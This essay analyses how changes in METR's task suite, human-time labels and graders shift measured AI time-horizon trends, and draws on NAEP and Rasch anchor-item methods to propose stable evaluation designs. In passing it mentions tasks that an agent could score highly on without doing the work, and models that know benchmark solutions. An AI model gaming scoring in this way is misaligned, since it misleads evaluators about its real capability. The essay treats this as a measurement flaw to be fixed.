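METR's revision of its task suite is the best real example of a trend line moving when the tasks and labels it is based on change. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed 26 human completion times and 40 task definitions. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or edited tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get a high score without doing the work.

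| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the three oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the revision lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell, one by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the other by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the middle of the period, rose by only 7%. Among the newer models, OpenAI's o3 rose by 29%, GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. In the notation above, the revision changed the trend about as much as a γ of 1.26 would have. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of models, which isn't exactly the same for the two trends.

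GPT-4's horizon is easy to move because it lies between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. When they let the curve bend in that range, the horizons of some systems of GPT-4's generation moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. A 57% fall in GPT-4's horizon may therefore represent a small change in how many tasks it solved, but GPT-4 is at the start of the trend, where a change has the most influence on the slope.

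The trend since 2019 hardly moved, because its earliest points are GPT-2 and GPT-3, and METR did not change their estimates. The straight line fits slightly less well than before because the points in the middle dropped and the latest ones rose.

METR notes that the new estimate of 131 days is inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as METR explains, the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Changing only about a third of the suite moved it almost to the edge of that range. The two suites overlap heavily, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 155 tasks in common and warns against treating their results as independent.

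The speed-up in horizon growth doesn't depend on the revision. On the old suite, horizons had already doubled every 109 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole period. Some readers still saw the revision as proof of acceleration. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* said that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, though it allowed that METR's choice of tasks might be responsible. The post also says that progress on Epoch's index became about twice as fast in early 2024. That index uses no human times, so errors in METR's labels can't explain its acceleration.

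### Relabelling or a different mix of tasks?

METR changed the labels, the tasks and the software that runs the agents all at once. It had been using its own program, Vivaria, and moved to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. To show how much the software mattered, METR published horizons for three models under every combination of suite and program, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
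|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With either program, the new suite lowered GPT-4o's horizon, raised o3's and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost unchanged. The steeper trend therefore comes mainly from the change of suite. The size of these effects is less certain. The new suite raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and 53% under Inspect, and some of that difference is luck in individual runs. On the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 also scored significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them.

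The new suite's effect is harder to divide between new labels and new tasks. Zhao treats errors in human times and the composition of the suite as separate sources of bias, but METR's announcement gives only the combined effect of changing both. A rough calculation suggests that the relabelling had the smaller effect. The 26 tasks with new times are 11% of the suite. If METR had doubled all 26 times, and the tasks were spread evenly over the range of lengths, the geometric mean of the labels would have risen by 8%, and horizons by roughly as much. To raise GPT-5's horizon by 55% through relabelling alone, METR would have had to multiply the 26 times by more than 40.

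This understates what relabelling could do, because many tasks in the suite take people only a few seconds and have little influence on GPT-5's horizon. Suppose only 100 tasks matter and all 26 relabelled ones are among them. Those 26 labels would still have to become more than five times as long on average, and the labels of short tasks would have to shrink to explain why GPT-4's horizon fell. Corrections that large, with short and long tasks moving in opposite directions, are unlikely, so the 73 new tasks, the 15 removals and the 40 changed definitions probably caused most of the change. This fits METR's explanation that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

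Adding tasks to a suite also adds new difficulty labels. METR had timed people on six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite, but on only five of the 31 in the new one, so nearly all the added long tasks have estimated times. If GPT-5 solves a new "ten-hour" task, the task may be an unusually easy ten-hour task, which is a matter of task mix, or a four-hour task with a bad estimate, which is a labelling error. AI models' results don't show which explanation is right.

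An outsider could use METR's published data to isolate the effect of relabelling by refitting the old results with new times for only the 13 tasks whose time changed but whose definition did not. Dropping the 15 removed tasks and then adding the 73 new ones would show the effect of each step, although the tasks with new definitions would need to be run again.

### What happens when the human times are uncertain

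METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler instead included the uncertainty in these times when calculating the horizons and doubling times. The uncertainty came from tasks with few successful attempts, from failed attempts, and from tasks that no person had completed.

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is believable, because Barry's analysis in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies a factor of about 2.2 for a single timing.

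If everyone METR timed were slow by the same factor, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time would stay the same. At 131 days per doubling, this error would move the date of any milestone by about five months.

Counting failed attempts, which gives an increase of 28% to 47%, also changes the level of the trend line a lot, but by nearly the same proportion for each model. Even if the weakest model had the smallest increase and the strongest had the largest, the trend would gain only a fifth of a doubling, compared with the roughly six and a half doublings that METR's new suite shows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

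ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that can't be tested with the public data. The labels on long tasks would then be too short relative to those on short tasks, so γ would be below 1 and METR would be underestimating the speed of progress. Suppose the people timed on tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were twice as fast as those timed on tasks near GPT-4's. The real growth between the two models would be seven and a half doublings, and the doubling time would be about 114 days rather than 131. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. With an identifier for each person, researchers could compare the same people's performance on tasks of different lengths.

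### The long tasks that nobody timed

In a note for METR, Kwa reports Tom Cunningham's objection that one-sided errors in the estimated times of long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

Kwa's defence, that an error of one doubling is small in a range of 13, assumes that the error is spread over the whole range. Suppose instead that labels are accurate up to one hour, then increasingly overstate task length, until a task labelled 16 hours really takes eight. The labels then span four doublings where the true times span three, so γ is 4/3 on that stretch. A horizon that truly doubled every 175 days would seem to double every 131. If the labels instead understated task length, so that a task labelled 16 hours really took 32, γ would be 4/5, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of about 105 days.

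A factor of two is plausible, since a fifth of METR's estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. Random errors partly cancel out, but an error that all the estimators share does not. The sensitivity checks that Kwa cites added independent noise to the labels, so they don't address Cunningham's objection. ErnestScribbler's results are more relevant because they include a systematic error, but a systematic error that applies equally at every task length doesn't change the slope either.

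The newest points show how much the estimated doubling time can depend on the labels. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five. Taken literally, that is one doubling every two months. Barry's correction for noisy labels reduces the later model's horizon to seven hours and 38 minutes. If the earlier model needed no correction, the pace would be one doubling every four months. It probably needs some, so the doubling time would be between two and four months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because so many of the long tasks have guessed times. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

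Statistical errors can distort a trend line in the same way as labelling errors. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. If the horizons at the end of the trend since 2023 fell by 20% and those at the start stayed the same, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 138. METR could fix this error by changing its code, but correcting the labels on long tasks would take thousands of hours of skilled work.

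Changes in the labels can also look like changes in the rate of progress. Moss found that four different growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. That analysis treats the human times as known. If the labels of long tasks become steadily more inflated, steady exponential growth will look as though it is speeding up, and we can't tell from the horizons alone whether the acceleration is real.

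### Could relabelling produce a 50-point rise?

In Anthropic's chart of success by tier, the rate for the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months. Suppose Claude hadn't improved at all, and the whole rise came from easier tasks entering the tier. If Claude solves a share q of those tasks, and they make up a share s of the tier at the end, then:

0.76 = (1 − s) × 0.26 + s × q

s = 0.50 / (q − 0.26)

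| Success rate on the incoming tasks (q) | Share of the final tier they make up (s) | Growth of the tier if no tasks leave it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 13.5 times |
| 90% | 78% | 4.6 times |
| 100% | 68% | 3.1 times |

Even if Claude solved every incoming task, those tasks would have to make up more than two thirds of the tier. If it solved 76% of them or fewer, no amount of relabelling would be enough. The same limits apply when the labels stay fixed and users bring easier open-ended work, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how the tasks got into the tier.

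Ordinary drift is unlikely to do this. When raters' standards slip, they mostly move tasks up from just below the boundary. Claude would have to solve more than three quarters of those tasks but only a quarter of the tasks just above the boundary. In the example with 300 tasks, Claude's solve rate on the hard tier started at 20%. Moving tasks into that tier from the others can't raise the rate above 58%, and even reaching 58% would require labelling every easy task hard.

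Relabelling could still account for part of the rise. Suppose that, at the end of the period, Claude solves 90% of the tasks that relabelling has moved into the tier. If those tasks make up a fifth of the final tier, the success rate on tasks that meet the original standard is 72.5%, and the real rise is 46.5 points. If they make up two fifths, the real rise is about 41 points. They would have to make up 64% of the tier for the real rise to be only 25 points.

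Less relabelling is needed if the sessions leaving the tier are failures, which could happen if the grader sees how each session ended. To raise the success rate from 26% to 76% with no real progress, the grader would have to move 89% of the failures out of the tier and keep every success. That is hard to believe, but a weaker bias could still matter. If the grader labelled failures fairly at the start but was giving half of them an easier label by the end, a true success rate of 61% would appear as 76%, and 15 points of the 50-point rise would be spurious.

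Much of the rise is therefore probably real, unless the judge that decides which sessions succeeded also became more lenient. None of these calculations cover that possibility. Monthly counts of the sessions in each tier would help narrow the range. If the open-ended tier's share of all sessions stayed the same, a large one-way flow of easier tasks into it would be unlikely, though tasks could still have moved in both directions between tiers.

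## How test makers hold a scale steady

School testing also produced a misleading trend in 1986. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969, found that reading scores had fallen steeply in two years among 9- and 17-year-olds. The officials in charge didn't believe it. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and that the test publishers and states NAEP consulted had seen no similar decline. Officials considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset the pupils.

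Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling and scaling. They suspected changes to the test but couldn't estimate their effect from the existing data. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, list these changes. The 1986 test reused passages and questions from 1984 but grouped and ordered them differently. Reading had shared a booklet with writing in 1984, but in 1986 it shared one with subjects such as maths and science. Pupils had a minute or two longer for each section, but more questions to answer. The ink colour and line length changed, and pupils filled in an oval instead of circling their answer.

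### The 1988 experiment

To measure the effect of these changes, NAEP drew two random samples of pupils at each age in 1988. One sample took the test as it was given in 1984, and the other as it was given in 1986. The average scores differed by two to eight points, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. At ages 13 and 17, the gaps were larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984, so layout and timing could affect scores more than 13 years of real change in reading.

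But the changes to the test didn't explain everything. The gap was smallest at age nine, although nine-year-olds' scores had also fallen steeply. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of experts blamed the test, but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the declines were real. The final analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), found a slight decline at all three ages in 1986 and a recovery by 1988. Zwick (1992) later attributed the steep drop only "in part" to the altered order and context of the questions.

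The 1990 analysis is best known for its advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure" (quoted in Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). Zwick, Beaton and colleagues also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how NAEP was split into two assessments. The main assessment could follow changes in what schools teach, while the trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. Running both was expensive, but a single test can't easily serve both purposes. AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) notes that a test has to stay the same to measure change, but becomes outdated if nobody revises it. Evaluators of AI agents have the same problem, and their tests become outdated much faster.

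### Linking two editions with anchor items

Most testing programmes can't reuse a whole test because questions leak or become dated, so they keep only some questions, called anchor items, unchanged from one edition to the next. They use these items to put both editions on the same scale.

This is necessary because the zero of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, so a stronger group of test takers can make every item look easier. Suppose four anchors have these difficulties in two editions:

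| Anchor | Old edition | New edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

A, B and C have all moved down by 0.5, and the distances between them are the same as before. The simplest explanation is that the scale has shifted by 0.5 because the new group is stronger. Researchers therefore add 0.5 to everything in the new edition:

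value on the old scale = value on the new scale + 0.5

A test taker's ability of 0.3 in the new edition becomes 0.8 on the old scale, and a new item's difficulty of 1.2 becomes 1.7. Researchers can now compare the difficulties of the new and old items, although nobody in the old group saw the new items.

Anchor D's old difficulty was 0.5, so after the shift it should have come out at 0.0. It came out at −1.2, so it has become 1.2 units easier relative to the other anchors. This is called item parameter drift, and researchers would normally drop D from the link. If they kept it and averaged all four changes, the shift would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and every new test taker's ability would be estimated 0.3 too high on the old scale.

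Keeping D would also make the sound anchors look faulty. With a shift of 0.8, A, B and C each appear to become 0.3 units harder, although they haven't changed. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* describes this artefact, which appears when items drift mostly in one direction. On an agent benchmark, leaked tasks that became easier could make the tasks that hadn't leaked look harder.

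The calculation assumes that D changed and that A, B and C stayed the same. The results would be identical if D had stayed the same and the other three had each become 1.2 units harder. Researchers choose the first explanation because it involves a change in only one item. If every anchor became easier by the same amount, perhaps because teachers were preparing pupils for those questions, the link would show a rise in ability and no drift.

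Harvey Goldstein made a similar objection in 1983. In Kolen's summary, Goldstein argued that changes in the items are hard to separate from changes in the ability they measure, and that relative comparisons, such as whether the gap between boys and girls is narrowing, are more useful than absolute trends. He later wrote in *Measuring educational standards* that there is no purely objective statistical way to measure changes in standards. NAEP has continued to measure absolute trends, but it checks its items for drift.

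### Finding the items that moved

Some drift is easy to explain. Kolen describes a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because acid rain was in the news. *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger, 1988) examined ten years of results from a physics test for American school leavers. It found that questions became relatively easier or harder depending on their topic, as schools changed which parts of physics they emphasised. It found no drift in the questions' discrimination, which is how sharply they separate strong pupils from weak ones.

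They also proposed statistical procedures for detecting drift, and researchers have since developed many others. One that testing programmes often use with the Rasch model is the robust z:

z = (D − median of D) / (0.74 × IQR of D)

D is the change in an item's difficulty between two calibrations. The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the range containing the middle half of the changes, and multiplying it by 0.74 gives roughly the standard deviation if the changes follow a bell curve. Using the median and IQR prevents a few badly drifting items from escaping detection by distorting the average. For example, if a large set of anchors has a median change of −0.5 and an IQR of 0.4, an item that changed by −1.7 is 1.2 below the median, and dividing by 0.74 × 0.4 gives a z of about −4. Researchers usually flag items with a z above about 2 or below about −2.

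*MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (He, 2022) applied the robust z to an adaptive test that many American schools use. It took about 9,800 items first calibrated before May 2013 and recalculated their difficulties from tests taken between 2017 and 2019. The robust z flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of the items, depending on the subject. These low percentages don't show that the difficulties were stable, because the method compares each item's change with the typical change. If the changes follow a bell curve, it flags about 5% of items however large the typical change is.

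A fixed limit is more informative here, and a common one treats an item as suspect if its difficulty has moved by more than 0.3 units. In most subjects, at least 80% of the items stayed within that limit, while in maths just under 80% did. The old and new difficulties were correlated above 0.99.

Other methods can also account for the uncertainty in each difficulty estimate. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Procedures to Detect Item Parameter Drift* tested several on simulated data and found that psychometrician Frederic Lord's method worked best, but only if researchers assumed that the chance of guessing an item correctly hadn't changed.

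### How much drift matters

Item drift usually has a small effect on the average score. In one study, rescoring thousands of old tests with the new difficulties changed the average ability in each subject and term by no more than 0.03 units, though one pupil's maths score fell by half a unit. The changes in the averages were small partly because only 11% to 38% of the items on a typical test had a new difficulty.

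Simulations give similar results when drift is limited. *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* simulated leaked items that only some test takers had seen in advance, and found a very small short-term effect on the estimated difficulties. It also cites simulations by Babcock and Albano (2012), in which a Rasch scale could remain stable for about 15 years if items drifted little and test takers' ability changed only moderately. Substantial drift or large changes in ability greatly shortened that period.

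Drift does more damage when it affects some groups and not others. *Psychometric Consequences of Subpopulation Item Parameter Drift* found that this kind of drift in anchor items is associated with links and ability estimates that differ between groups. The AI equivalent would be an anchor task that leaked into one company's training data. Large testing programmes can miss such problems. TIMSS, an international maths and science test, treats its anchors as unchanged, but Park, Lee and Xing (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, found signs that 21 of them drifted between 1999 and 2007, and also found two hidden groups of test takers.

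### A design for agent charts

Evaluators could build an agent chart around a fixed, private set of anchor tasks. The NAEP experiment suggests also fixing details that seem unimportant, such as the scaffold, the time limit and the wording of the instructions. METR's change of software lowered GPT-4o's horizon even on the old suite, so the software that runs an agent can matter as much as the layout of a test booklet.

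The anchors should cover the same kinds of work as the whole suite. Mazzeo and von Davier note that NAEP's 2005 and 2007 assessments shared 77% of their reading sections and 70% of their maths sections, whereas PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, based its reading trend on only 28 of its original 141 questions. They know of no research that establishes how many anchors are enough. They suggest judging a trend by whether different sets of suitable items give about the same result. Evaluators could calculate a separate agent trend from each of several random halves of the anchors and check whether the trends agree.

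Each task should be labelled before any agent attempts it, with a record of the date and who assigned the label. Labelling first prevents the outcome from influencing the label. The standard can still drift between tasks labelled in different years, so evaluators also need graders to label some of the same tasks.

Suppose that in June evaluators replace the model that grades task difficulty. They have the old and new graders label the same 400 requests from that month. The old grader labels 100 of them hard, and the agent succeeded at 30 of those, or 30%. The new grader labels 140 hard, and the agent succeeded at 56 of those, or 40%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the labels, because the agent's results on the 400 requests are the same. A chart of the success rate on hard requests over time should show a separate line for each grader, both including June, instead of a single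 line that jumps by ten points.

Subtracting ten points from all later results would be risky, because the difference could change with the mix of work. Evaluators should keep running the old grader on a sample each month while it's available. They should also keep one fixed sample that every future grader labels. If they compare each grader only with the one before it, the errors accumulate. With an independent standard error of three points at each change of grader, the standard error after four changes is six points.

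Test makers check human markers in a similar way, by having current markers score answers from earlier years. This overlap is only a reliable link if the old grader's standard has stayed the same, and *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that human raters' characteristics often change between tests. Having a model grader relabel a few hundred old requests would show whether it still applies its original standard.

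Human-time labels need a different kind of link between periods. When METR hires new contractors, it could have some of them repeat tasks that earlier contractors completed. If the new group took 25% longer on the same tasks, METR could shorten its other new labels accordingly. But individual times vary so much that, with the errors Barry measured, detecting a 25% difference with reasonable confidence would take about 120 tasks, each timed once in each period. That would be affordable for half-hour tasks but very expensive for 16-hour tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

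Finally, evaluators should rerun old models whenever they revise the suite and publish the results under both the old and new labels. NAEP's bridge study did something similar, but it needed two random samples, because pupils who had taken one version would have been better prepared for the other. Evaluators can use a stronger design and give both versions to the same AI model, because its first run doesn't affect its second. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) explains that NAEP prefers to link tests through equivalent groups of test takers rather than common items, because an item can behave differently in a new context. For the same reason, rerunning old models is better than relying on anchor tasks alone.

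### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

Reading scores changed so little between 1971 and 1984 that a new test booklet could affect them more. AI agents improve so quickly that anchor tasks, which are repeated from one edition to the next, soon become useless. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success on a task multiplies the odds by 81, which is about 6.3 doublings. With a slope β of 1 and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the best agents would make that improvement in about 23 months. If they solved an anchor task 10% of the time in one annual edition, they would solve it 53% of the time in the next and 92% in the one after. Many individual tasks would probably saturate even faster, because agents tend to succeed or fail at a given task consistently.

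The advice to wait for two consecutive assessments before using a new question would therefore use up about half of an anchor's useful life. To follow it, evaluators would need to publish new editions every few months. The 15 years that a Rasch scale can last in simulations isn't a realistic guide either, because those simulations are based on only moderate changes in ability.

A frozen set of anchors can still work if it includes tasks well beyond the best agents' current ability. Each edition would retire anchors that nearly every agent solves and add harder ones, and the anchors of middling difficulty would link it to the previous edition. Evaluators can't compute the difficulty of the hardest tasks until some agent succeeds, but they can establish in advance how long the tasks take humans. Testing weaker agents also keeps easy anchors useful for longer, since a task that the best model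 always solves may still distinguish between two small models.

Old models can be an unreliable link between suites because companies withdraw them. METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models on its revised suite. Open-weight models are the best remedy, since evaluators can store a copy of each model and its scaffold and run both on every new suite. But their strengths may differ from those of the highest-scoring closed models, so evaluators should use several from different developers. For closed models, evaluators can save the files and transcripts from each run. A new success judge can then score the old work after the model is withdrawn, but this doesn't show how the model would have done on new tasks.

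Even when old models are still available to retest, their results may not give a simple way to convert between the old and new scales. METR's new suite lowered GPT-4o's time horizon but raised o3's. Unless this was due to chance variation between runs, no single factor can convert old horizons into new ones, and the only honest option is to publish both sets.

Anchor tasks are also harder to keep private than the questions in a school exam. To test a closed model, evaluators usually have to send the tasks to the company's servers, and the company could learn from them even if nobody published them. Contracts that forbid the company to keep the data or train on it reduce the risk. Running the anchors less often than the rest of the suite would reduce it further, but would produce fewer data points.

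The hardest problem is deciding what to do with an anchor that drifts. If anchor D required an agent to operate a computer by mouse, and new models had just learned to click accurately, D would become easier because of real progress. Dropping D would give an estimated improvement of 0.5 units, while keeping it would give 0.8. Both figures are defensible, because 0.5 measures progress on the work the other anchors cover, while 0.8 also includes a skill that happens to make up a quarter of the set.

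Evaluators can investigate the cause by writing new private versions of the task. An agent should do well on these if it has learned the skill, but not if it has memorised the original solution. If all the mouse-based anchors become easier together, as whole topics did in the physics test, a new skill is a more likely cause than a leak. Evaluators should then keep those tasks on the chart, perhaps with their own line, and use the other anchors to link editions. Whatever the cause, they should publish the trend with and without the drifting tasks, because the decision to drop them is partly a judgement about what the chart is meant to measure.

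The relative comparisons Goldstein preferred avoid all of these difficulties when applied to AI. Evaluators can run two models on the same tasks in the same week and compare them without linking results across years. But this shows only which model is ahead, and people usually look at charts of AI progress to find out how fast the whole field is advancing.

### Which agent evaluations already do this

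METR comes closest to the full design. It keeps some tasks private, times most of its shorter tasks independently of AI results, and reran the old models it could when it revised its suite. It also ran a small bridge study, testing three models on both suites with both programs. But it doesn't appear to have a permanent anchor set that it calibrates separately, and it hasn't published a comparison of new and earlier contractors on the same tasks.

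Epoch's index already uses test takers to link its benchmarks, through models that have been tested on more than one of them. But it gives each benchmark a single difficulty for the whole period, so a benchmark that leaked halfway through would distort the link without being flagged. SWE-bench Verified has fixed tasks and fixed time bands, but it is public, and models' knowledge of its solutions shows why anchors must also be private.

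Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of how different graders label the same requests for its success-by-tier chart. This would be one of the easiest remedies to add, because Anthropic's graders already read sessions in bulk, and relabelling a few thousand stored requests wouldn't require new human timings or access to old agents.
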